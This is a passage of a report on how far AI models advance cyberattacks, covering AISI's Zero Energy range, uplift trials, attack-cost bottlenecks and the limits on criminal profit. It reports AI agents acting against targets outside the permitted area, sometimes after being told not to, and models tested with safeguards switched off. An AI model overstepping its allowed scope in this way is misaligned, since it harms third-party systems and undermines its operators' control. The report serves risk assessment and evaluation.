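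AISI was surprised to see the models form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, combine what they learned from different systems, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this in any earlier range. In February, Bengio and colleagues had described agents that lost track of an operation and could not recover from simple errors. An agent with those faults would be unlikely to finish a 15-hour attack 12 times in a row.

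AISI says the results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both models for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal, and Zero Energy is evidence of this second ability.

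Irregular had found earlier that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with AISI's finding, because Irregular mostly tested individual products, while AISI tested a whole network. An intruder can sometimes get through a network because of how its parts fit together, even if each part is secure. "Hardened" also has no fixed meaning, and AISI's network had some gaps.

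### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the released model had tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who want fuller access.

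The automatic protection running on each machine did not stop the Astra models, but no security team was watching the network, and no person or AI system responded to warnings. The test therefore cannot show whether the models would have stayed hidden, or kept their access once somebody noticed them. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeds at only about half of its evasion tasks, which gives some reason to doubt that they would have. A typical run also took 15 hours, which would have given an alert security team time to respond.

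AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The models had no login details, but AISI says they in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. In the building supplier's case, this is like starting after an employee had opened the false invoice. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also begin after the attacker has gained access, so none of the three ranges shows a model getting into a company from outside.

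Two other conditions made the task easier for the models. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had only the security updates available before September 2026.

Some conditions probably made the task harder. Zero Energy lacks the cloud services, forgotten old equipment and real employees to deceive that give intruders openings in ordinary companies. The models also had no internet access. AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve on these results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". But the network is small, which leaves a model with less to search. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

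### Whether partial automation still describes the frontier

In April 2026, the strongest models could fairly be described as partly automating attacks, with a person still doing or directing some of the work. Mythos Preview failed to finish 7 of its 10 runs on a weakly protected network, so an attacker relying on it would usually have had to step in. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research computers without human help after receiving its goal. AI can now go beyond partial automation when the intruder is already inside a small network that nobody is monitoring.

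It still describes how criminals and spies use AI. In Anthropic's September cases, people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. A cyber range leaves these tasks out, because AISI chooses the target and the run ends as soon as the model has control. The models those attackers used were also weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy. Downloadable models were even weaker in July, when GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. Someone who relies on a downloadable model may therefore still have to step in when it gets stuck.

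With the strongest models, the reason for keeping a person involved in an attack has begun to change. Until the spring of 2026, an operator had to stay because the model would probably get stuck. An operator with unrestricted access to a model like GPT-6.2 Astra might instead stay to evade detection, choose what to steal or avoid attacking the wrong victim. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it, which should help show whether such a model could also manage the first break-in alone.

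## How much does AI help when a person stays in charge?

A model that can't finish an attack alone may still make the person using it much more effective, or it may waste that person's time. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI help. With the chatbots of 2024 and 2025, most of the gains were too small or too uncertain to distinguish from chance. In an experiment published in November 2026, people who had an AI agent found nearly three times as many security flaws as people without one.

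### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people at one or more levels of skill and set them an attack task on practice systems. One group can use AI. The comparison group gets the same task and time, with search engines and ordinary hacking tools but no AI. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups at random. If people chose their own group, the AI group might do better only because more capable people had joined it.

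The researchers then compare how many people finished, how far the others got and how long they took. A study that includes both novices and experts can also test whether AI lowers the skill an attack requires. The clearest sign would be novices with AI doing as well as experts without it.

The difference can also be negative, since bad advice wastes time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a primary term because the name does not specify the direction of the effect, the design of the study or the quantity measured.

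Studies also need to define "novice". *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to hacking competitions who used an AI agent, and compared their results with other entrants'. The newcomer was a skilled IT professional, so nobody can tell how much of their performance came from the AI.

Researchers must also decide whether to train participants in using AI and whether to switch off the model's safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology, discusses both choices, and they matter just as much in hacking studies. A study with untrained people and normal safeguards estimates how much help a casual user gets from a public service. To estimate the most help a determined attacker could get, researchers need trained people and a model that doesn't refuse.

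### Meta's study of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early study of 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B model in a chat window. The researchers divided the challenges into phases, from studying the network to gaining wider rights on a computer, and counted how many phases each person completed.

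Novices completed 22 percent more phases with the model and spent about 9 minutes less on each. Experts completed 6 percent fewer and saved less than 2 minutes per phase. Results varied so much between people that chance could explain all these differences. No novice finished a whole challenge, with or without the model.

Everyone used the AI in the second hour, so skills learned in the first hour could be mistaken for a benefit of the model. Other problems may have hidden a benefit. Some sessions overlapped with participants' meetings, and some participants didn't like to interrupt the model while it was writing. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their study could detect only large effects. The study is good evidence that Llama 3 did not greatly improve anyone's abilities, but it doesn't rule out a modest gain.

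### The RAND trial and its follow-up

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that avoided the problem of order by giving AI to only half the participants. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains. The AI group used leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

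On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those results can't show which group was closer to succeeding.

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect it. If 12 of 40 novices finished without AI and 19 of 40 finished with it, the difference would be 17.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.5 points worse to 38.5 points better. Researchers would need nearly 120 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference. The RAND result is therefore weak evidence of a gain, not evidence that AI made no difference.

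AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them with every later step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The speeds include only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker novices to finish, their slow times would have made the AI group look slower than it should.

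The trial, published in May 2026, was out of date within a month. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours and used their models as chatbots. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

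Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do these tasks. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it with novices. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. Both the models and the way of using them had changed since the trial, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better models from that of the switch to agents.

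A real case is consistent with this. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner broke into 14 companies while AI agents did the work, but left serious gaps in the operation.

### Forty testers and an AI agent

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested people who had an agent rather than a chatbot. They recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by breaking into systems with permission. The researchers paired the testers, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network and report as many flaws as possible. The AI group used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused to help with permitted testing. They also ran the same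 agent once on its own.

| Result | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Average actions against forbidden targets | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would very rarely happen by chance. The share of people who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI. Ignoring the pairing, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 20 to 70 points, and even the low end is a substantial effect. The AI cost only about $7.50 per person.

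The participants still intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight and a half minutes each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. In a separate survey of 167 people with testing experience, 87 percent of those who used AI said they still had to intervene at least sometimes. Nearly all the replies came from mainland China, and people chose whether to answer, so other testers may work differently.

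AI also made the testers' work more alike. Of the 13 people who reached the internal network with AI, 12 got in through the same application. People without AI found 16 flaws that nobody in the AI group reported, including a critical one. An attacker needs only one way in, so this similarity matters little on a single network, but across many networks it could lead AI-assisted attackers to miss the same flaws.

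The AI group also reported more findings that were wrong or duplicates. Reviewers rejected 105 of its 411 findings (about 26 percent), compared with 27 of 139 (19 percent) from the other group. The rejection rate was only moderately higher, but reviewers had to check almost four times as many wrong or duplicate findings.

Fifteen of the 20 people with AI took at least one action against a target outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 without AI. Sometimes the agent did so after the person had told it not to. Criminals have no permitted area, but an agent that acts against systems other than its target gives defenders more chances to notice it.

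### Why a test of AI alone can mislead

When Yu and colleagues ran an AI agent without a person, it scored about 10 points above the average for people using the same agent, so its score overstated how many flaws a person with AI would find. But the run understated how far into the system such a person could get, because the agent alone never reached the internal network and 13 of the 20 people with AI did.

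People helped the agent in ways that a solo test doesn't measure. Working alone, the agent spent its time on one application that got it no further. One participant saw that progress there had stalled and sent the agent to another application, which led inside. When the agent told another participant that it had run out of options, the participant asked it to keep looking and also got in. A low token budget can also lower a solo score, since AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

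Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together can make progress that is hard for either alone. One run of the AI alone is weak evidence that such progress is hard for AI, because an agent that gets into the internal network half the time would still have a 50% chance of failing in any single run. The researchers would have needed about 20 solo runs to match the evidence they had for people.

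A person can also limit what a model achieves. One participant stopped testing after accepting the agent's conclusion that there was no way forward. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of those participants had to ask at least three more times. Researchers who test a model without a human operator often remove its safeguards, so their scores don't reflect the delay that refusals cause.

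Solo tests may also give a model a clearer goal than a real attacker has. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models solved 9 of 10 challenges, and the company thought the hidden flags helped by giving them a definite end point. Without one, agents struggled to tell what mattered from what only looked interesting. A skilled person can make that judgement for the model, but a novice may be no better at it than the model is.

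### Whether novices or experts gain more

In the Meta and RAND studies, novices seemed to gain more than experienced people, though neither study established the difference. Data from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, suggest the opposite. SecurityBrief UK reports the company's analysis of a three-day competition with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Overall, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it. Among elite teams, the figure was up to 4.1 times, while less skilled teams did worse.

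The competition didn't assign AI to teams at random, so if the elite teams that used it were also the most committed, part of the 4.1-fold difference would have existed without AI. Both patterns could also be real if AI's effect depends on the task. Many technical people would finish an easy attack chain without help, so AI has little room to raise their success rate. On hard challenges, a strong team can direct several agents and discard their mistakes, while a weak team may follow a wrong suggestion for hours.

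AI can also make attackers careless. Selena Larson of the security firm Proofpoint sees many mistakes and little sign of greater sophistication among attackers who rely on AI, as Coker (2026) reports in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*.

### Phishing with and without a person checking

In phishing, an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or give up a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of producing phishing emails. The researchers randomly assigned 101 people to four groups and recorded who clicked.

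| Who produced the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email, for comparison | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person checking and improving its work | 56% |

The AI searched the web for each recipient and wrote a personal email based on what it found. The information it found was accurate and useful for 88 percent of recipients. Heiding and colleagues report that a year earlier, models had needed a person's help to match experts.

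Each group had about 25 people, so the two-percentage-point advantage of human supervision amounts to half a person. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 points worse to 30 points better, so the experiment can't show whether supervision helped. The gap between the AI emails and the ordinary scam is far too large to be due to chance.

The experts sent one email to their whole group, which worked because the recipients were all connected with universities. AI would save more labour with a large and varied audience, for which a person would have to write many versions. The researchers measured the saving on a very small sample, timing themselves as they compiled four profiles by hand. Nobody in the experiment lost any money, so they used an economic model to estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for larger audiences.

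The click rates are probably higher than a criminal would get, because the recipients had signed up for a study, told the researchers where they worked or studied, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. A click also doesn't by itself give an attacker access to anything. Larger studies have followed, including one in a large organisation and one on personalised phishing at a 2026 security conference, both listed in *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI-written phishing.

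### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI with people rather than giving people AI to use. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for security flaws in a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, has a supervising model that assigns work to other agents and a separate component that checks their findings. The researchers counted only its first ten hours of work because they had asked the professionals to work for at least ten.

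The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall. It submitted 11 findings, of which 9 (82 percent) were valid. Each finding earned points for severity and technical difficulty, so the ranking depends partly on the formula the researchers chose. But this version would still have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings.

The other version also submitted 11 findings, but only 6 were valid, and five of the ten professionals outscored it. Across both versions, 15 of 22 findings were valid (68 percent), compared with 69 of 71 for the professionals (97 percent). ARTEMIS also struggled with programs that it had to operate through windows and buttons.

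Lin and colleagues give a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" and $60 an hour for a professional tester. The $18 may not apply to the version that came second. The $60 is a general rate, whereas the study's participants received $2,000 each, or up to $200 an hour. Neither the $18 nor the $60 includes the cost of checking false reports, and a member of the research team watched the agents at all times.

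The scaffold made a large difference on this network. With the same model, GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and a simpler scaffold scored 19.4. The two were almost level on the Cybench puzzles, at 48.6 and 45.9 percent, so the puzzle scores were little indication of the gap on a real network.

### Which results still hold

Meta and RAND tested chatbots that attackers no longer have to rely on. On RAND's own challenges, the follow-up supersedes the finding that AI gave people little measurable help. ARTEMIS's ranking probably underestimates what agents can do now, because its models date from 2025. There is little reason to expect newer models to write less convincing phishing emails than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the exact click rates describe only one small group of people in 2024.

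False reports have remained a problem for longer, as Yu and colleagues' rejected findings show. Stronger models may make fewer of them, since Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

No large public trial has given people the strongest models of late 2026. RAND's 157 participants used models from 2025, and the 20 people in Yu and colleagues' AI group used a model chosen partly for its willingness to help. So nobody can say precisely how much a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would help a novice or an expert.

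The value of human steering may also be falling. The testers who redirected their agent were making up for its poor choice of where to look. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs without such help, so a person could not have raised its success rate there. A trial of human steering with that model would need to use a harder target or measure whether people made the attack faster or harder to detect.

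## Which steps cost attackers most, and how far does automating them raise output?

An attacker who hands a step to AI can spend the time or money saved on another attack. How many more attacks this allows depends on how much time or money the step used to take and on what else the attacker has to do before earning anything. Google DeepMind's 2025 study of attack chains gives the most detailed public estimate of the time or money each step takes.

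### How DeepMind's framework works

Rodriguez and colleagues argued that defenders can't tell from a model's score on a hacking puzzle where to spend their money. They thought the main danger was that AI could make expensive steps cheap, so they proposed a four-stage method for tracking the price of attacks as statisticians track inflation, using a "basket of cyber goods".

1. Choose representative attack chains. The team picked seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They include phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic until it fails) and attacks through previously unknown flaws.
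2. Find the bottlenecks in each chain, the stages that take a large part of an attack's time, money or skill. The team used incident records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and a survey of specialists.
3. Test AI on those bottlenecks. The tests should measure how long the AI takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets.
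4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", an estimate of how far a model could lower the cost of whole attacks.

The fourth stage remained mostly a plan. The team published success rates for one Gemini model and a chart of possible savings at each stage, but no score in hours or dollars. A success rate is hard to convert into a saving. A model that solves 30 percent of malware puzzles may reduce the time or money spent on malware by much less than 30 percent, because somebody has to find the failed attempts and redo them.

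AI companies' safety frameworks differ in how much they use the idea of bottlenecks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model would qualify by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", and does not use DeepMind's cost score.

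### What ten specialists estimated

For the survey, the DeepMind team chose 13 exceptionally damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian nuclear equipment, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, and large data thefts from Target, Equifax and Marriott. Ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated the cost of repeating these attacks without AI, assuming a Google security expert of median skill did the work.

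Each specialist estimated a range of working days and direct expenses for every stage of two attacks. Two specialists assessed each of seven attacks, then read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. One specialist assessed each of the other six, and a second commented on the estimate. The team converted working days into dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's resources.

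| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the attack tools) | 9 of 13 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

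The shares add up to about 100 percent, so they are apparently averages over all 13 attacks, not just those in which a given stage was a bottleneck.

The third row is distorted by a 2020 attack in which spies got into many organisations through a tampered software update from the company SolarWinds. Without that case, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its average share falls from 17.6 to 11 percent. For the average share to fall that much, this stage must have taken about 97 percent of the resources in the SolarWinds attack. This one long spying operation makes the last stage look like the most expensive part of an attack, although it was one of the cheapest in the other 12 cases. Excluding SolarWinds also raises weaponization's average share to about 39 percent.

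The percentages weight every attack equally, regardless of its cost. If the dollar figures are also averages over all 13 attacks, weaponization accounts for more than 60 percent of the total cost of the 12 attacks other than SolarWinds. A few very expensive tools probably explain the difference.

These are the judgements of a few people at one company about attacks chosen because they did unusual damage. Most criminals spend far less on preparing tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that the cybercrime underground already relies heavily on old, ready-made scripts and exploits, so AI can save less on preparing tools there. The high Google salary matters less than it seems to because it raises all labour costs in the same proportion. A bigger problem is that the seven stages end with the theft or damage and leave out the work of collecting and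 laundering money.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up a program only as far as the parts that cannot use them allow. The same arithmetic applies to any job with several parts. If a share *a* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Here 1 − *a* is the fraction of the original time spent on work that got no faster, and *a*/*s* is the fraction still needed for the rest. However large *s* becomes, the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − *a*). The formula works for costs as well as for time.

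If AI made weaponization free, the other stages would still cost 64 percent of the original total, so the same budget would pay for 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI only cut the cost of weaponization to a tenth, the budget would pay for about 1.5 times as many. Further savings on that stage would add very little, and the attacker would gain more from help with a second stage.

| Stages that AI takes over | Share of resources | Gain if they become ten times cheaper | Gain if they become free |
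|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 1.21 times | 1.24 times |
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 1.48 times | 1.56 times |
| Weaponization and reconnaissance | 55.1% | 1.99 times | 2.23 times |
| All three | 65.0% | 2.41 times | 2.85 times |

The gain of 1.6 times is an illustrative ceiling, not a forecast. It assumes that the attacker pays nothing for the AI, never has to check its work and keeps running the same kind of attack. The low figure for exploitation excludes exploits written in advance, which count as weaponization, so a model that is good at exploits could save money in both stages.

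The ceiling is lower for attackers who reuse their tools. In an invented example, a group spends $36,000 on a tool and $64,000 per victim on everything else. If it uses the tool once, getting the tool free allows 1.56 times as many attacks. If it uses the tool on ten victims, the tool costs $3,600 per victim, and getting it free allows 1.06 times as many.

### How many operations one person could oversee

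People's time also limits output. Anthropic estimated that people did 10 to 20 percent of the effort in GTG-1002's espionage campaign. If 20 percent of the work still needs a person, one operator can oversee at most five times as many operations as by hand (1/0.2). If only 10 percent does, the limit is ten times. This range is also illustrative, and it depends heavily on an estimate that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check. If AI's share rose to 99 percent, the limit would be 100 times.

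The calculation also assumes that people would otherwise have done all the work that AI did. Suppose a team needs 40 hours for an attack by hand. With AI, the team spends 20 hours, and the model does what would take a person another 80 hours, much of it searching where the team would never have looked. The team now does 20 percent of the effort but can run only twice as many attacks, because its time per attack has halved.

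False results also limit how much automation can raise output, because the operator has to check them. Suppose AI cuts the human part of a 40-hour attack to 4 hours, a tenfold gain in attacks per hour of human work. If the operator also spends 2 hours checking the model's findings, the gain falls to 40/6, or about 6.7 times. If each attack, with or without AI, also takes 4 hours of negotiating with the victim and moving the money, the total falls from 44 hours to 10, a gain of only 4.4 times.

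### Infrastructure and detection

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* likewise argues that, in general, automating a step that already took few resources and was easy to repeat changes little. For example, a group that uses AI to write more phishing emails may run short of suitable people to send them to, or of skilled staff to use the passwords it steals.

Some of the remaining limits are those of any small business. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercrime as entrepreneurship and examine how each type starts, how it grows and what eventually stops it growing. Criminals cannot raise money from investors, so they must fund growth from profits. In a summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Servers and services also need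 constant upkeep, and the paper *Crime is boring* describes tedious maintenance jobs that cybercriminals outsource to badly paid contractors.

Hughes and colleagues name administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as a main barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, and AI may take over some of this work. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that AI had made the most difference to schemes that were already highly automated, such as search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams. They saw little sign that AI had changed how the wider underground makes money. Their study appeared in March 2026 and did not cover state hackers or serious organised crime, so it is good evidence of how ordinary cybercriminals first used AI, but not of what the strongest models of late 2026 make possible.

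Detection limits output in a different way, because each attack gives defenders a chance to recognise the method and block it elsewhere. If a method has a 5 percent chance of exposure each time and stops working once defenders know about it, attackers will get 20 uses out of it on average. A group that works ten times as fast still averages 20 uses, but in a tenth of the time, so it would need new methods ten times as often to keep up that pace.

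Something similar happens when a new flaw becomes known. A specialist quoted by the Golden Gate Institute said ransomware groups all rushed to use an attractive flaw and ran out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. Attacks then fell until the next such flaw appeared.

Spies may be limited by something other than the effort of breaking in. Another of the institute's specialists said that state groups mostly lack intelligence about their targets, not technical ability. Some also hold back because they fear retaliation, or because a failed operation would expose sources and tools that took years to build.

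### Getting paid

A criminal who breaks into a system still has to turn access into money. Herley explains in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* why stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the balances they unlocked. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves needed "money mules", people who received a transfer and sent the money on in a way banks could not reverse. Each mule was useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limited the thefts, and stealing passwords faster would have made little difference.

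Other types of online crime show the same imbalance. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews studies in which the accounts, traffic and servers needed to start an attack were cheap and easy to expand, while ways of cashing out were scarce and slow to grow. In the spam trade, for example, a few banks processed most payments.

Cryptocurrency weakened this limit for ransomware. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists it among the changes that made modern ransomware profitable, because it gave criminals a cheap and reliable way to collect large sums. But victims still have to agree to pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Attacks claimed by ransomware groups rose by 50 percent in 2025,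 while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28 percent. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for the year, compared with $813 million in its first count for 2024, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* presents the same data as an 8 percent fall in total payments. That figure appears to come from comparing the early count for 2025 with a later, fuller count for 2024, which had grown to $892 million. Comparing the two early counts gives a rise of about 1 percent. In both comparisons, payments lagged far behind the 50 percent rise in claimed attacks.

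The share of Coveware's clients who paid attackers fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026, according to the firm's *adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). When attackers stole data without locking any files, 15 percent paid. Coveware advises extortion victims, so its figures exclude companies that never seek such advice.

Negotiation can also become a bottleneck. The ransomware group Cl0p used one flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to take data relating to more than a thousand victims. Lyne and MacColl point to signs that the group then had trouble managing so many. They expect AI to help criminals with this work before it helps them find more victims, because groups have long lacked the staff and language skills to read everything they steal. One extortion group, FulcrumSec, has already used a language model to search stolen data for material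 to use in negotiations. Lyne and MacColl found limited evidence that this is common, but if it spreads, the 4 hours in the earlier example would also shrink.

### The supply of worthwhile targets

Researchers disagree about whether attackers could run out of targets. Lyne and MacColl argue that the supply of possible ransomware victims is effectively unlimited because so many organisations are poorly protected. Herley argues that profitable victims are scarce and hard to recognise in advance, and that attackers can lose all their gains from them by spending time on unprofitable targets.

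Herley illustrates this with a population in which one target in 10,000 would be profitable. An attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to be profitable has to find a visible sign about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest, and few signs are that reliable. As profitable targets become rarer, the attacker also has to ignore a larger share of them, because only the most obvious ones are worth the risk.

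The two views conflict less than they appear to. Herley wrote when the internet had about two billion users, and most of his examples concern individuals, whose bank balances and willingness to pay are hard for outsiders to find out. Ransomware groups choose companies, which often publish their size and revenue. A shortage of recognisable targets is therefore more likely to limit fraud against individuals than extortion of companies.

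### Why the ceilings could be too low

Amdahl's law describes how much faster the same job gets done, but if attacks become cheap enough, criminals may also attack people and companies that were not worth the effort before. In Herley's example, an attacker whose costs fall by 90 percent can break even with one success in 200 attempts instead of one in 20. The visible sign used to pick targets then has to be only about 50 times as common among profitable targets as among others, which makes many more of the profitable ones worth attacking.

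Lower costs also change which software is worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. If that cost is $100,000 and each victim yields $500, the attacker needs 200 victims to break even and will ignore a program that only 50 organisations use. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, ten victims are enough.

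Evidence from before language models supports the first half of this argument. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that the high initial effort of developing an exploit would make mass attackers slow to adopt new flaws and lead them to exploit only one flaw per version of a program. Data on two million attack signatures supported both predictions. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI is starting to reduce this effort for small and badly maintained programs, which attackers used to leave alone. Nobody has measured how many extra victims this would create, but the gain could exceed 1.6 times.

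Attacks tailored to individuals may change in the same way. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose dog's name opens the account. Finding out one dog's name might be profitable, but finding out a million would have cost far more than the names were worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attackers who put effort into each victim must choose victims worth much more than average. Both arguments assume that researching a victim takes human labour, an assumption that is weaker now that AI can look up a person and write a convincing phishing email without human help, as Heiding and colleagues showed in 2024.

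One operator's maximum output also depends on human labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of people has held attacks back, and that replacing them with AI could produce far more attacks. Bengio and colleagues likewise expected full automation to remove this bottleneck. Amdahl's law supports this view for the intrusion itself, because maximum output rises without limit as the human share of the work approaches zero. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network without human help at a median cost of $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 such runs. Each success against a real network with active defenders would probably cost more.

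Even then, having to negotiate and launder money personally would limit how many attacks an extortionist could complete. In the earlier example, those tasks took 4 of the 44 hours that an attack required without AI. Even if the intrusion took no human time, the same person could complete at most 11 times as many attacks.

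## How do risk models turn test scores into estimates of attacks?

Amdahl's law limits how many more attacks could result from making some steps easier, but it can't be used to estimate how many people will attack, how often they will succeed or how much damage they will do. Researchers build risk models for that. The most detailed public model that starts from AI test scores comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, and its partners. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of nine kinds of attack. A language model supplied most of the estimates behind that result. Human experts assessed only one of the nine kinds, and they expected a much larger increase.

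### Nine scenarios and five grades of attacker

Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, victim and method, then kept combinations that were realistic, had often happened before and were likely to change with AI. They graded attackers on RAND's five-level operational capacity (OC) scale.

| Grade | Typical attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Phishing that diverts invoice payments |
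| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | A leading hacking institution, usually a state's | Sabotage of a small power company; sabotage of a large one |
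| OC5 | A top-priority operation by a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

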